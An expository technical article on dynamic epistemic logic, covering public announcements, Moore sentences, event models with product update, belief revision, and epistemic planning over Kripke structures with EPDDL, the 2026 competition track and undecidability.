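The order of the announcements matters. If Anne speaks first, her statement deletes only (5,4), and Bob immediately knows that she has 3. At (3,2) he would not know her number, because (1,2) would still be possible. So if he now announces that he knows her number, Anne can rule out (3,2) and conclude that Bob has 4.

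The philosopher John Searle held that when a speaker asserts something, it should not be obvious to speaker and hearer that the hearer already knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* argues that a better requirement is that the statement is not yet common knowledge. Bob's announcement in the original order meets this requirement but not Searle's, and it changes the structure.

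One also has to choose the right formula to represent an announcement. In an example from the same article, Ann and Bob each hold a card that could be red or white, and each sees only their own. Both cards are red. Ann says, "We do not both have white cards." Deleting the world where both cards are white leaves three worlds. But Ann can know that her statement is true only if her own card is red, so she has revealed that it is red. The formula to announce is therefore "Ann knows that the cards are not both white", which leaves only the two worlds where her card is red.

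### Rewriting formulas about announcements

Plaza's logic has axioms that reduce every formula about announcements to one without them. The axiom for knowledge is

[φ!]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [φ!]ψ).

If φ is true, agent i knows ψ after φ is announced exactly when i knows beforehand that ψ would be true after the announcement. The corresponding axioms for negation and conjunction also move the announcement inwards, until it applies only to basic facts. For a basic fact p, [φ!]p is equivalent to φ → p, since announcements don't change the facts. Announcing φ and then ψ has the same effect as announcing φ ∧ [φ!]ψ, so one long statement could take the number puzzle from five worlds to two.

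The method fails for common knowledge because, after an announcement of φ, chains of arrows can pass only through worlds where φ was true, and the operator C_G cannot express this restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes a solution by van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi, who replaced C_G with an operator for common knowledge relative to a formula, which follows only chains through worlds where that formula is true.

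### Announcements that make themselves false

People don't always come to know what they hear in a true announcement. Suppose neither Anne nor Bob has looked at the coin, and a friend who has seen it tells them, "The coin shows heads, and Anne doesn't know it." The formula for this statement, p ∧ ¬K_a p, is true at h and false at t, so the announcement deletes t. Now Anne has access only to h, so she knows the coin shows heads, and the friend's statement has become false.

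Logicians call such formulas Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Anne can never know p ∧ ¬K_a p. If she did, she would know p, but by axiom T it would also be true that she doesn't know p. She learns from her friend that the statement was true just before the friend made it.

A formula is *successful* if it is always true after a truthful announcement of it. Basic facts are successful, and a successful formula becomes common knowledge once somebody truthfully announces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by van Ditmarsch and Kooi that every formula built from basic facts and their negations using only "and", "or", K_i and common knowledge is successful. This holds because K_i φ requires φ to be true at all accessible worlds, and deleting worlds leaves fewer to check. By contrast, ¬K_a p requires an accessible world where p is false, and an announcement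 can delete all such worlds.

An announcement can be informative even if it becomes false once it is made. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, describe a muddy children puzzle with three children, A, B and C. A and B are dirty and C is clean, and it is common knowledge that at least one child is dirty, so there are seven possible worlds. A and B announce together that neither of them knows whether they are dirty. This deletes the world where only A is dirty and the one where only B is. Now A and B both know that they are dirty, so what they said is no longer true. If they then announce that they know, only the actual world remains, and C knows that she is clean.

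Moore sentences also limit what anyone can find out. Frederic Fitch's argument shows that if there are any unknown truths, some truths are unknowable. Van Benthem suggested reading "knowable" as "known after some announcement". On this reading, anyone can come to know whether a given basic fact is true, because somebody can announce the answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But no announcement can give Anne knowledge of p ∧ ¬K_a p.

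### Event models and product update

A public announcement gives everyone the same information. When Anne looks at the coin, she learns something that Bob doesn't, even if he is watching. Baltag and colleagues, who first presented their theory in 1998, describe events with the same kind of structure as states, because agents can be uncertain or mistaken about what is happening just as they can be about the facts. An *event model* is a tuple (E, Q_1, ..., Q_n, pre, post), where

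- E is a finite, non-empty set of events;
- Q_i, for each agent i, is a relation between events, and e Q_i f means that when e happens, agent i considers it possible that f is happening;
- pre gives each event e a formula pre(e), the *precondition*, which has to be true for e to happen;
- post gives the effects on the facts. For each event e and basic fact p, post(e)(p) is a formula, and p is true after e exactly if this formula was true before e.

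An action is an event model with one event marked as the one that actually happens. The original presentation of the theory has no postconditions, but mentions that adding them would be easy.

*Product update* combines an epistemic state (M, w*) with an action whose actual event is e*. It is possible only if pre(e*) is true at w*. The new actual world is (w*, e*), and the rest of the new structure is:

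- W′ = {(w, e) : w ∈ W, e ∈ E and M, w ⊨ pre(e)}
- (w, e) R′_i (v, f) if and only if w R_i v and e Q_i f
- V′(p) = {(w, e) ∈ W′ : M, w ⊨ post(e)(p)}

The first formula gives one copy of each world for each event that can happen in it. Under the second, an agent considers (v, f) possible at (w, e) if and only if the agent considered v possible at w and considers f possible when e happens. An agent who has ruled out v has therefore also ruled out every copy of v, so agents never forget. They learn by telling events apart, and by knowing that an event can happen only in worlds where its precondition is true.

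A public announcement of φ is an event model with one event, whose precondition is φ, and an arrow from the event to itself for each agent. Anne's open look needs two events, "Anne sees heads" with precondition p and "Anne sees tails" with precondition ¬p. Anne can tell these events apart, but Bob can't. Product update with the initial coin state gives two worlds, one for each event. Anne has access only to the actual world, and Bob has access to both. This is the same structure that the modeller earlier wrote down directly.

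Event models are easy to get slightly wrong. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, van Eijck models a similar peek at a coin, in which Alice sees heads while Bob and Carol look on. Bob and Carol can't tell the actual event from a second one, which can happen whether the coin shows heads or tails. The update then gives three worlds, and at two of them Alice has learned nothing. Bob considers these two possible, so he doesn't know that Alice knows how the coin lies, although van Eijck lists Bob's knowing this among the results. Giving the second event the precondition "the coin shows tails" fixes the problem. Baltag and colleagues mention that one of their event models was the last of several versions.

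An event model doesn't have to include what the agents already know about the facts. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob leaves his red card face down on the table and goes out for a moment. When he returns, he doesn't know whether Ann has looked at it. The event model has three events: Ann sees red, Ann sees white, and Ann doesn't look. Bob knows his card is red, so the precondition for Ann seeing white is false at every world he considers possible, and after the update he doesn't consider it possible that she saw white. The same event model therefore also works when Bob hasn't seen his own card.

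Postconditions are necessary when actions change the facts as well as what agents know. Suppose Anne turns the coin over without looking, while Bob watches. A single event with post(e)(p) = ¬p turns the copy of the heads world into a tails world, and vice versa. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses simpler postconditions, which can only make a fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Turning the coin then takes two events, one for heads and one for tails, and neither agent can tell them apart. Any event model can be converted to this form, but the result can be exponentially larger.

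Bolander gives the example of a father trying to collect a parcel without knowing which of two post offices has it. When he tries the first office, one of two events happens. Either the parcel is there and he gets it, or it isn't and the facts stay the same. He can tell which event happened, so if he leaves empty-handed, he has still learned that the parcel is at the other office.

Product update also preserves bisimulation, so one can contract a state before updating it without changing which formulas are true afterwards. It only partly preserves equivalence up to a fixed depth. If two states agree on all formulas up to depth b, and the formulas in the action have depth at most d, the updated states are guaranteed to agree only up to depth b − d. Bolander and colleagues credit this result to Bolander and Lequen.

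### A secret look

Suppose that Anne looks at the coin in secret, and Bob has no idea that she might have done so. The initial state is the two-world coin structure in which neither has looked, with h as the actual world. The event model has three events and doesn't change any facts:

| Event | Precondition | Anne considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s_h**: Anne sees heads | p | s_h | n |
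| s_t: Anne sees tails | ¬p | s_t | n |
| n: nothing happens | p ∨ ¬p | n | n |

Two worlds and three events give six pairs. The pairs (t, s_h) and (h, s_t) are impossible because Anne can't see heads when the coin shows tails, or tails when it shows heads. This leaves four worlds, and (h, s_h) is the actual one.

| World | Coin | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(h, s_h)** | Heads | (h, s_h) | (h, n), (t, n) |
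| (t, s_t) | Tails | (t, s_t) | (h, n), (t, n) |
| (h, n) | Heads | (h, n), (t, n) | (h, n), (t, n) |
| (t, n) | Tails | (h, n), (t, n) | (h, n), (t, n) |

The second formula of product update determines the arrows. For example, Anne has no arrow from (h, s_h) to (h, n) because she doesn't consider n possible when s_h happens. No arrow leads to (t, s_t) from any other world, so it is unreachable from the actual world and a program can delete it.

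At (h, s_h), Anne has access only to that world, so she believes that the coin shows heads. Bob has access to (h, n) and (t, n). At both of them, Anne has access to a heads world and a tails world, so she believes neither that the coin shows heads nor that it shows tails. Bob therefore wrongly believes that Anne doesn't know which side the coin shows. Anne is aware of his mistake, because the only world she has access to is the actual one, where he makes it.

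The same facts hold in the worlds (h, s_h) and (h, n), but Anne's beliefs differ. Bob's relation is no longer reflexive, because he has ruled out the actual world. It is still serial, transitive and Euclidean, so his beliefs satisfy KD45.

Different arrows between events can represent different kinds of suspicion. Baltag and colleagues describe a variant of their story in which A and B whisper to each other while C pretends to be asleep. C thinks she may have heard them, but A and B are sure she heard nothing. Modeling this takes four events, and updating the seven-world state gives 24 worlds. According to *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs* (2024), repeated product updates can make a structure grow exponentially.

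### An agent with no worlds left

Now suppose that somebody publicly announces, "Anne believes that the coin shows heads." This is true at (h, s_h) and false at (h, n) and (t, n), so the announcement deletes the two worlds that Bob considered possible. He now has no accessible world, so every formula B_b φ is trivially true. He believes that the coin shows heads, that it shows tails, that Anne has looked, and that she hasn't, and Anne believes that he believes all this.

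The same thing happens to C in Baltag and colleagues' story if she is really asleep while A and B talk and the two later announce that they know whether they are dirty. Baltag and colleagues call this an anomaly and say that C should surely suspect cheating or a miscalculation, but they don't try to model this.

The problem arises because Bob had ruled out what actually happened. Suppose instead that he always considers all three events in the coin example possible. After the secret look, he then has access to all four worlds, and the announcement leaves him with only (h, s_h). He correctly concludes that Anne looked and that the coin shows heads.

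Agent i has no accessible world at (w, e) exactly if, for every event f that i considers possible when e happens, i believed at w that pre(f) was false. Later updates can't give i an accessible world in worlds that descend from (w, e), because every new arrow comes from an old one. Postconditions let updates change structures very freely, but *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* still has to assume that agents whose beliefs are consistent at the end had consistent beliefs at the start.

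This can't happen if the relations in both the state and the event model are equivalence relations, because product update then gives equivalence relations again. Each property carries over:

- Reflexive: if w R_i w and e Q_i e, then (w, e) has an arrow to itself.
- Transitive: if (w, e) has an arrow to (v, f), which has one to (u, g), then w R_i u and e Q_i g, so (w, e) has an arrow to (u, g).
- Euclidean: if (w, e) has arrows to (v, f) and (u, g), then v R_i u and f Q_i g, so (v, f) has an arrow to (u, g).

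These properties only require further arrows between worlds already in the structure, so deleting other worlds can't violate them. Seriality requires every world to have an arrow to some world, and an update can delete all the worlds that a remaining world's arrows point to. Combining a KD45 state with a KD45 event model therefore doesn't always give a KD45 state. Van Eijck calls this a "glitch" and traces the difference to a theorem. The properties preserved by both products and deletions are exactly those expressible by universal Horn sentences, and seriality is not one of them.

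### Keeping beliefs consistent

One way to avoid the problem is to let agents reject information that contradicts their beliefs. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) calls such agents sceptical. If Bob is sceptical, he ignores the announcement and continues to believe that Anne is ignorant. His beliefs remain consistent, but no evidence can correct them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes a logic in which φ can be announced only if it is true and every agent considers it possible. This rules out the announcement about Anne, so the logic doesn't specify how Bob should react to it. With several agents, the restriction doesn't always preserve seriality either. Suppose the only world Anne considers possible is one where φ is true but Bob believes it is false. The restricted announcement deletes that world because Bob doesn't consider φ possible there, leaving no world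 that Anne considers possible.

Alternatively, agents can accept the announcement and repair their beliefs afterwards. In *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023), an agent with inconsistent beliefs privately adopts new ones. In one example with three children, a, b and c, an announcement leaves b and c without accessible worlds. After their repairs, all three correctly believe that only a is muddy. But because each repair is private, each child also believes that the other two have inconsistent beliefs. The choice of new beliefs is also ad hoc, so a can't predict what b and c will believe.

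The best-known solution gives agents weaker beliefs from the start. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, illustrate it with Alice, who believes that she locked her office door. Bob tells her that it was open, and she trusts him. If the door is locked in all her accessible worlds, his announcement leaves her with none. But she probably thought an open door was unlikely, not impossible. A *plausibility model* therefore replaces her accessibility relation with an order on the worlds, from most to least plausible, and she believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones.

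Events also have a plausibility order. After an update, (w, e) is at least as plausible as (v, f) if e is strictly more plausible than f, or if e and f are equally plausible and w is at least as plausible as v. New information thus takes priority over old beliefs. Alice initially considers the locked world more plausible than the open one. Bob's testimony consists of two events, "the door was open" and "the door was locked", with the first more plausible than the second. After the update, the open world is more plausible, so Alice believes that the door was open. The locked world remains in the model, and later evidence could make it the most plausible again.

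This also helps Bob with the coin. To model him, we need a version with both knowledge and belief. Agents know what is true at every world they haven't ruled out, and believe what is true at the most plausible of those worlds. Suppose Bob hasn't ruled out any of the four worlds but ranks (h, n) and (t, n) above the two where Anne looked. He believes, but doesn't know, that she is ignorant of how the coin landed. After the announcement that she believes the coin shows heads, only (h, s_h) remains, so he too believes it shows heads.

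The modeller has to specify a plausibility order for every agent, and the structure has to include every event that might later surprise an agent, however unlikely. If Bob has ruled out a secret look completely, ranking the remaining worlds doesn't help him. In most theories of belief revision, an agent who revises their beliefs with φ believes φ afterwards, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this fails for Moore sentences. Bob can accept "the coin shows heads, and you don't believe it", but he can't believe it afterwards.

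Belardinelli and Zhang make two further objections to plausibility models. The first is that plausibility orders are transitive, so an agent who believes something always believes that she believes it. This rules out an employer who sincerely professes to believe in gender equality but whose hiring decisions reveal a belief that one gender is more qualified. The second is that plausibility models can't represent the change in belief that a hedged announcement should cause. If Bob says only that Alice's door *might* have been open, she should stop believing that she locked it but form no new belief about the facts.

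One proposed operation on ordinary Kripke structures adds worlds instead of removing them. If Alice believes φ, an announcement that φ might be false gives her access to worlds where φ is false. If she doesn't believe φ, nothing changes. Suppose φ is the claim that the door was closed. If Bob tells her after the announcement that it was open, she has a world left in which it was. The operation places no conditions on the accessibility relations, so Alice can be wrong about her own beliefs. It satisfies only some of the standard laws for giving up beliefs, as expected, because those laws don't allow for changes of belief that also change which formulas about belief are true.

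## How an epistemic planner uses Kripke structures

An epistemic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given epistemic state to one where a goal is true. It stores the state as a Kripke structure and uses product update to compute the state that an action would produce.

### From sets of facts to epistemic states

In classical planning, the simplest form of automated planning, a state is the set of facts that are true, and all other facts are false. An action has a precondition, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which add facts to the set or delete them. Burigana and Fabiano's example uses the four blocks that their cameras watch. Block b₂ is on b₁ in the left column, and b₃ and b₄ stand alone in the middle and right columns. A mechanical arm can move a block if nothing is on top of it and its destination is free. The goal is to have b₄ on b₁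 and b₃ on b₂. The arm can reach the goal in four moves by putting b₂ onto b₃, then b₄ onto b₁, then b₂ in the empty right column, and then b₃ onto b₂.

The states and actions form a graph, and a plan is a path from the initial state to a goal state. The graph is usually too large to write down. If the father in Bolander's example has to collect n parcels, each parcel can be at the post office or at home, so there are at least 2ⁿ states, even though a plan needs only a few actions per parcel. Planners therefore take a short description of the actions as input and compute states only as they reach them.

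A single set of facts can't represent uncertainty. If the father doesn't know which of two post offices has his parcel, the planner can use a *belief state*, which contains one set of facts for each possibility. This is enough to find a plan that works in both cases, such as trying the first office, then the second, and then going home.

But a belief state leaves out what the father will learn during the plan. After he tries the first office, the belief state contains both the outcome where he has the parcel and the one where he doesn't. He can't predict the outcome while planning, but he will see it when he tries. Bolander calls this *plan-time* uncertainty. *Run-time* uncertainty, such as not knowing where the parcel is when he arrives at the first office, remains while he carries out the plan. A belief state represents both kinds in the same way.

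Bolander notes that a planner for a single agent would only need to sort the possibilities into groups that the agent can tell apart at run time. With several agents, the planner also has to represent what each agent thinks about the others. If the parcel is a birthday present for the father's daughter, for example, his goal is to have it without her knowing, and an epistemic state can represent this too.

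### The planning task

An epistemic planning task consists of

- an initial epistemic state s₀;
- a finite set of actions, each an event model with a marked event;
- a goal formula, which can be about the facts, about what agents know or believe, or about both.

A plan is a finite sequence of these actions in which each action's precondition is true when the action is taken and the goal is true at the end. Thomas Bolander and M. B. Andersen introduced this kind of planning in *Epistemic Planning for Single and Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) uses the same three ingredients to define the plan existence problem, which is to decide whether a given task has a plan. In *Epistemic Planning* (2025), Burigana credits Bolander and Andersen with the theorem that no algorithm can do this for every task.

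| | Classical planning | Epistemic planning |
|---|---|---|
| State | A set of true facts | An epistemic state |
| Action | A precondition and effects | An event model with a marked event |
| Next state | Add and delete facts | Product update |
| Goal | A formula about the facts | A formula about the facts and the agents' knowledge or beliefs |

Classical planning is the special case in which the initial state has one world, each action has one event, and every agent has an arrow from the world to itself and from each event to itself. Combining one world with one event gives one world, so every agent knows all the facts throughout the plan.

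### The search loop

The usual method is to search forwards from the initial state. The planner keeps a queue of states it has yet to examine, which at first contains only s₀, and a store of all the states it has found. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a state from the queue. If the goal is true there, stop and return the actions that led to it.
2. For each action, check whether the precondition of its marked event is true at the marked world.
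3. If so, compute the product update.
4. Contract the result.
5. Compare the contracted state with the stored ones. If it is new, add it to the store and the queue.

Steps 1 and 2 are model checking. The state must determine the truth of formulas of any modal depth, because the goal and the preconditions can both be about beliefs. In one of Burigana and Fabiano's examples, an agent can secretly move a block only if it believes that nothing is on top of the block or its destination.

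In step 3, the planner has to determine which events can happen at every world, not just the marked one, and which facts each event would change there, because the new structure also contains copies of worlds that agents merely consider possible. The labelling procedure for model checking provides this information, since it already computes the truth value of a formula at every world.

Product update preserves bisimulation, so a sequence of actions is a plan from the contracted state if and only if it is a plan from the original state. The planner can therefore delete the original.

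Step 5 is trivial in classical planning, where the planner only has to look up a set of facts. With epistemic states, this lookup misses repetitions because product update gives the worlds new names each time. The planner could test the new state for bisimulation with every stored state, but Burigana points out that this takes a lot of computation. Ordered partition refinement makes the lookup work again by using the block numbers as the names of the worlds in the contraction, so bisimilar states have identical contractions.

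The planner also must choose which state to take from the queue. Breadth-first search takes states in the order it found them, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. Heuristic search takes the state that seems closest to the goal, which is often much faster but can produce a longer plan. It needs an estimate of the distance to the goal, which a Kripke structure doesn't provide directly. Some planners estimate this distance by counting how many parts of the goal formula are already true. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) instead obtains estimates from a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes graphs as input. Kripke structures suit such a model because they are graphs with labelled points and arrows.

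### Why planners store Kripke structures

A planner could also store the agents' knowledge as a set of formulas. Burigana distinguishes planners that do this from those based on dynamic epistemic logic, which store Kripke structures. The steps of the loop explain why Kripke structures became the common choice for planners that place no limit on nested beliefs.

A finite structure determines the truth value of every formula, however deeply nested. A set of formulas would have to list each level of nesting or leave the planner to deduce it. Deducing whether the goal follows from a set of formulas is a validity problem, which is much harder than model checking.

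Storing formulas also makes updates harder, because the planner has to work out which of them remain true after an action. When Anne secretly looks at the coin, none of Bob's beliefs should change, including his beliefs about Anne's beliefs about him. Product update ensures this with the event "nothing happens". Pairing the old worlds with that event produces a copy of the old structure, and Bob's arrows lead into the copy. The updated structure is another epistemic state, so the planner can apply the same five steps to it.

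The drawback is that the structure can be very large and can't leave a question open. If the modeller doesn't know whether Bob has heard that Anne likes coins, a set of formulas can omit the matter. In a structure, Bob either has this belief or lacks it at each world, so the modeller has to choose one of the two or use several marked worlds.

### A two-step plan with the coin

Suppose that neither Anne nor Bob has looked at the coin, which shows heads, and that each of them can look in secret. The goal is that both know which side is up and each believes that the other doesn't. Each agent has a single relation, for belief, so "Anne knows which side is up" means here that she has a true belief about it:

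α = (p ∧ B_a p) ∨ (¬p ∧ B_a ¬p).

Let β be the same formula for Bob. The goal is then

α ∧ β ∧ B_a ¬β ∧ B_b ¬α.

Its modal depth is 2. In classical planning, the two looks would be pointless because the coin never moves and the set of true facts stays the same.

The initial state has two worlds. After Anne secretly looks, three worlds are reachable, as in the earlier example. At the marked world u, she has seen heads. At the other two, h and t, nobody has looked, and Bob considers only these two possible. At u, α and B_b ¬α are true, but β is false because Bob doesn't know which side is up.

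Bob's secret look has the same three events with the roles reversed. Three worlds and three events give nine pairs, of which three are impossible because Bob can't see heads when the coin shows tails or the other way round. One more pair, in which only Bob has looked and saw tails, is unreachable from the marked world. Five worlds remain:

| World | Coin | Who has looked | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
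|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w** | Heads | Both | u | v |
| u | Heads | Only Anne | u | h, t |
| v | Heads | Only Bob | h, t | v |
| h | Heads | Nobody | h, t | h, t |
| t | Tails | Nobody | h, t | h, t |

At the marked world w, Anne has access only to u, where the coin shows heads and Bob considers both sides possible. She therefore correctly believes that the coin shows heads but wrongly believes that Bob doesn't know which side is up. Bob has access only to v, where the same is true with the names exchanged. So the goal is true at w.

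The number of reachable worlds has gone from 2 to 3 to 5, although there are only two valuations, heads and tails. Contraction can't reduce this number because the four heads worlds differ in whether Anne considers tails possible and whether Bob does, so partition refinement separates them all in its first round.

If the two secret looks are the only actions, breadth-first search needs six product updates to find this plan. Two updates from the initial state give one state in which only Anne has looked and one in which only Bob has. From the first, a second look by Anne changes nothing, while a look by Bob gives the five-world state. From the second, a look by Anne gives the same five-world state, and a second look by Bob changes nothing. Step 5 discards the three repeated states. The planner then takes the five-world state from the queue and finds that the goal is true. Without the comparison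 in step 5, it would have added the three repetitions to the queue as new states to search from.

### One marked world or several

This search started from a state in which only h is marked. It therefore represents the point of view of an omniscient observer, who already knows that the coin shows heads. Someone who has not seen the coin but wants to arrange the two looks needs a plan that works whether the coin shows heads or tails.

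To represent this, planners allow an epistemic state to have a non-empty set W_d of marked worlds, also called *designated* worlds. A formula is true in the state if it is true at every marked world. Actions can likewise have several marked events. An action is applicable if each marked world satisfies the precondition of at least one marked event, and a pair (w, e) is marked after the update if both w and e were.

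In the coin example, the organiser marks both h and t, and marks both "sees heads" and "sees tails" for each secret look. The number of reachable worlds now goes from 2 to 4 to 8, because the planner also has to track what happens if the coin shows tails. After both looks there are two marked worlds, one for each side, and the goal is true at both, so the same plan works whichever side is up. There is no plan to make Anne believe that the coin shows heads, because at the marked tails world her look makes her believe that it shows tails.

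When a state has several marked worlds, a formula and its negation can both fail to be true in it. For example, before anyone looks, neither "the coin shows heads" nor "the coin doesn't show heads" is true in the organiser's state.

A state represents agent i's point of view if every arrow of i's from a marked world leads to a marked world. Bolander calls this a *local* state of i, and a state with one marked world a *global* state. In the actual world, Burigana and Fabiano's right-hand camera can't tell whether the hidden block b₁ is on the left or in the middle, so its local state marks both worlds. The formula "the left camera knows that b₁ is on the left" is true in the global state but not in this local state, because it is false in the world where b₁ is in the middle.

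Neither Anne nor Bob could adopt the coin plan as their own. If Anne believed that the goal had been reached, she would believe that Bob knows which side is up. She would also believe that she believes he doesn't know, which under KD45 implies that she believes he doesn't know. Axiom D rules out such contradictory beliefs. The goal can be reached, but only by someone else or by accident.

Marked worlds also distinguish plan-time from run-time uncertainty. When the father arrives at the first post office, both of his possible worlds are marked, and his arrows connect them. After he has tried to collect the parcel, both worlds are still marked, but no arrow connects them. While planning, he can't tell which world will be actual, but in both he knows whether he has the parcel.

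An unpredictable event such as a public coin toss has the same form, with two marked outcomes that every agent can tell apart. Burigana and Fabiano use this form to represent *conformant* planning, in which one sequence of actions has to work from each of several initial states. The planner combines these states in one structure, with no arrows between them, and keeps all their marked worlds. A plan for the combined state then works from each initial state. Because the sequence can't branch, the father visits the second post office even if he already has his parcel.

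### Describing actions: mA* and EPDDL

Writing event models by hand is tedious and error-prone because they list arrows for every agent. Two action languages let the modeller write a shorter description, from which a program generates the event model.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* calls mA* the most widely accepted comprehensive action language for this kind of planning. Chitta Baral and colleagues developed it from 2015 on. Its states are Kripke structures, and its syntax resembles English. The modeller describes what an action does and which agents observe it. An agent can be fully observant (observes the action and its result), partially observant (knows only that the action is taking place), or oblivious (is unaware of it). In the open look at the coin, Anne is fully observant and Bob is partially observant. In the secret look, Bob is oblivious.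 The language derives the arrows between events from this description.

These categories cover actions that change the facts, actions that let agents sense a fact, and announcements. Each kind has a public form and some more private forms. The Epistemic Forward Planner, first published in 2018, takes tasks written in mA*. Its 2020 version searches breadth-first over Kripke structures, contracts them and checks for repetitions, as in the loop above. However, mA* fixes the list of possible perspectives in advance. For example, it has no category for an agent who wrongly believes she is observing the action.

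The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language (EPDDL), which Burigana and Fabiano published in January 2026, removes this restriction. It is modelled on PDDL, the standard language for classical planning problems since 1998. A PDDL description consists of a *domain*, which describes the available actions, and a *problem*, which gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. EPDDL adds *action type libraries*, in which each action type specifies a pattern of events, a list of observability types, and the arrows for each type. The modeller can define any types. For the secret look, the pattern has the events "sees heads", "sees tails" and "nothing happens", and the two observability types are fully observant and oblivious. The domain then supplies the preconditions and assigns a type to each agent.

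The assignment can depend on the state. In one example, an agent notices a block being moved unless the agent is distracted, so the same action has different event models in different states. Burigana and Fabiano show how to convert any action of this kind, in a given state, into an ordinary event model, and any event model into an action of this kind.

Giving each agent a single type for the whole structure can produce the wrong beliefs. Suppose Anne moves a block while Bob is distracted, but she believes that he is paying attention. The update gives Bob the arrows of an oblivious agent at every world, including the worlds that Anne considers possible. She then believes that he is paying attention and also that he noticed nothing. To avoid this, the modeller has to add a precondition that rules out mistakes like Anne's, or write separate events for the two cases.

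### The initial state and its file format

In EPDDL, the modeller can either list the initial state's worlds, arrows, facts and marked worlds, or write statements about common knowledge from which a program builds the structure. The program starts with one world for every possible valuation and gives every agent arrows between all of them. It then deletes each world that contradicts something commonly known. If it is common knowledge that agent i knows whether φ is true, the program also deletes i's arrows between worlds where φ has different truth values.

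In the coin example, the program starts with the worlds h and t and all the arrows. Given the statement "it is common knowledge that Anne knows whether the coin shows heads", it deletes her arrows between h and t, which gives the structure that results from her open look. The method is convenient, but its relations are always equivalence relations, so no agent can start with a false belief. It also allows at most one world per valuation, so it can't produce a state like the one after Anne's secret look, which has two heads worlds.

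Burigana's program *plank* translates an EPDDL description into JSON, a common text format for data. The state after Anne's secret look could appear in such a file as follows:

```json
{
  "worlds": ["u", "h", "t"],
  "relations": {
    "anne": {"u": ["u"], "h": ["h", "t"], "t": ["h", "t"]},
    "bob":  {"u": ["h", "t"], "h": ["h", "t"], "t": ["h", "t"]}
  },
  "labels": {"u": ["heads"], "h": ["heads"], "t": []},
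  "designated": ["u"]
}
```

The four entries correspond to the set W, the relations R_i, the valuation V and the marked worlds. The valuation is written as a list of the facts true in each world, so each world looks like a state in a classical planner.

### The 2026 competition

Planning researchers have held international competitions since 1998, but the first epistemic track was in the 2026 International Planning Competition, at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) in Dublin. Baral, Bolander and colleagues had proposed a competition track and an extension of PDDL at a 2017 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. One obstacle to a competition was that epistemic planners were hard to compare, because they used different input languages and allowed different kinds of action.

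Burigana and Fabiano organised the track. According to the website of the International Epistemic Planning Competition, planners could read the tasks in either EPDDL or JSON. They had to return a list of action names, or "null" if they found no plan. An empty list meant that the goal was already true. Planners that don't store Kripke structures could also enter if they translated the tasks into their own format.

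The organisers planned three levels of difficulty. The International Planning Competition's *call for domains* required Basic and Intermediate domains to use action types from the organisers' libraries. Hard domains came with their own libraries, so a planner could face kinds of action that its designers had not expected. The ranking depended first on the number of correctly solved tasks, then on how many tasks a planner could handle, and last on time and memory.

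Besides translating tasks, plank includes a simple breadth-first planner, which teams could build on, and a validator, which checks whether a plan is correct. A validator could catch errors like one in the EPDDL guideline, where an example planning task comes with a three-step plan that fails. The last step moves b₄ onto b₁, but in every world of the initial state another block is on top of b₁. The first two steps, an announcement and a look under a block, don't move any blocks, so the precondition of the last step is false.

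*Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (Burigana, 2026), a call for planners, set 30 April as the deadline for final versions and scheduled the contest for May and June. Competitors could not see the tasks in advance, so they could not tune their planners to those tasks. The ICAPS programme lists a session on the results, scheduled for 1 July, but no entrants or winners, so it does not show whether planners that store Kripke structures did better than the others.

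## What planning over Kripke structures costs

A classical planner with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states to search, so the search always ends, though it may take a very long time. An epistemic planner has no such limit. Each action can make the epistemic state larger, and contraction can't shrink it if the agents' beliefs about one another have become more complicated. As a result, no program can decide for every planning task whether a plan exists. Researchers have looked for restricted tasks that avoid the problem and for search methods that work well in spite of it.

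### How the search space becomes infinite

With a single agent whose knowledge obeys S5, the number of states is finite up to bisimulation. As Antonis Achilleos notes in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, such a state is bisimilar to one with at most one world per valuation, where every world is accessible from every other. The state can therefore be described by the actual valuation and a set of valuations that includes it. If there are N valuations, there are N choices for the actual one, and each of the other N − 1 is either in the set or not, which gives N × 2^(N−1) states.

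With one fact, N is 2 and there are 4 states, because the coin shows heads or tails and the agent either knows which or doesn't. With two facts, N is 4 and there are 32 states. With ten facts, the number of states has 311 digits but is still finite. An agent with KD45 beliefs can also rule out the actual valuation, which raises the number of states to N × (2^N − 1), or 6 for one fact.

Two agents and one fact are enough to produce infinitely many distinct states. The worlds can form a chain, like the one in the number puzzle, whose links alternate between Anne and Bob, with the actual world at one end and p false only at the other. If the chain has k links, E^(k−1) p is true at the actual world and E^k p is false. Chains of different lengths therefore satisfy different formulas, so no contraction can make them equal.

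Very simple actions can produce such chains. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, model the coordinated attack with two actions, one that sends the messenger from general A to general B and one that sends him back. Each action has two events, the messenger's arrival and his capture by the enemy. Only the recipient can tell which event occurred. Capture is possible in every world, so this event copies the whole structure. Arrival is possible only in the actual world, so it adds one new world in front of the copy. The state starts with two worlds and gains one with each message.

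The planner reaches Eⁿ of A's plan to attack after n messages. If the goal is common knowledge of the plan, no sequence of messages reaches it, but every message leads to a new state, so the queue never empties and the search runs forever.

Breadth-first search always finds a plan if one exists, because it tries shorter action sequences first and there are only finitely many of each length. If no plan exists, the search may never stop. The plan existence problem is *decidable* for a class of tasks if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, yes or no.

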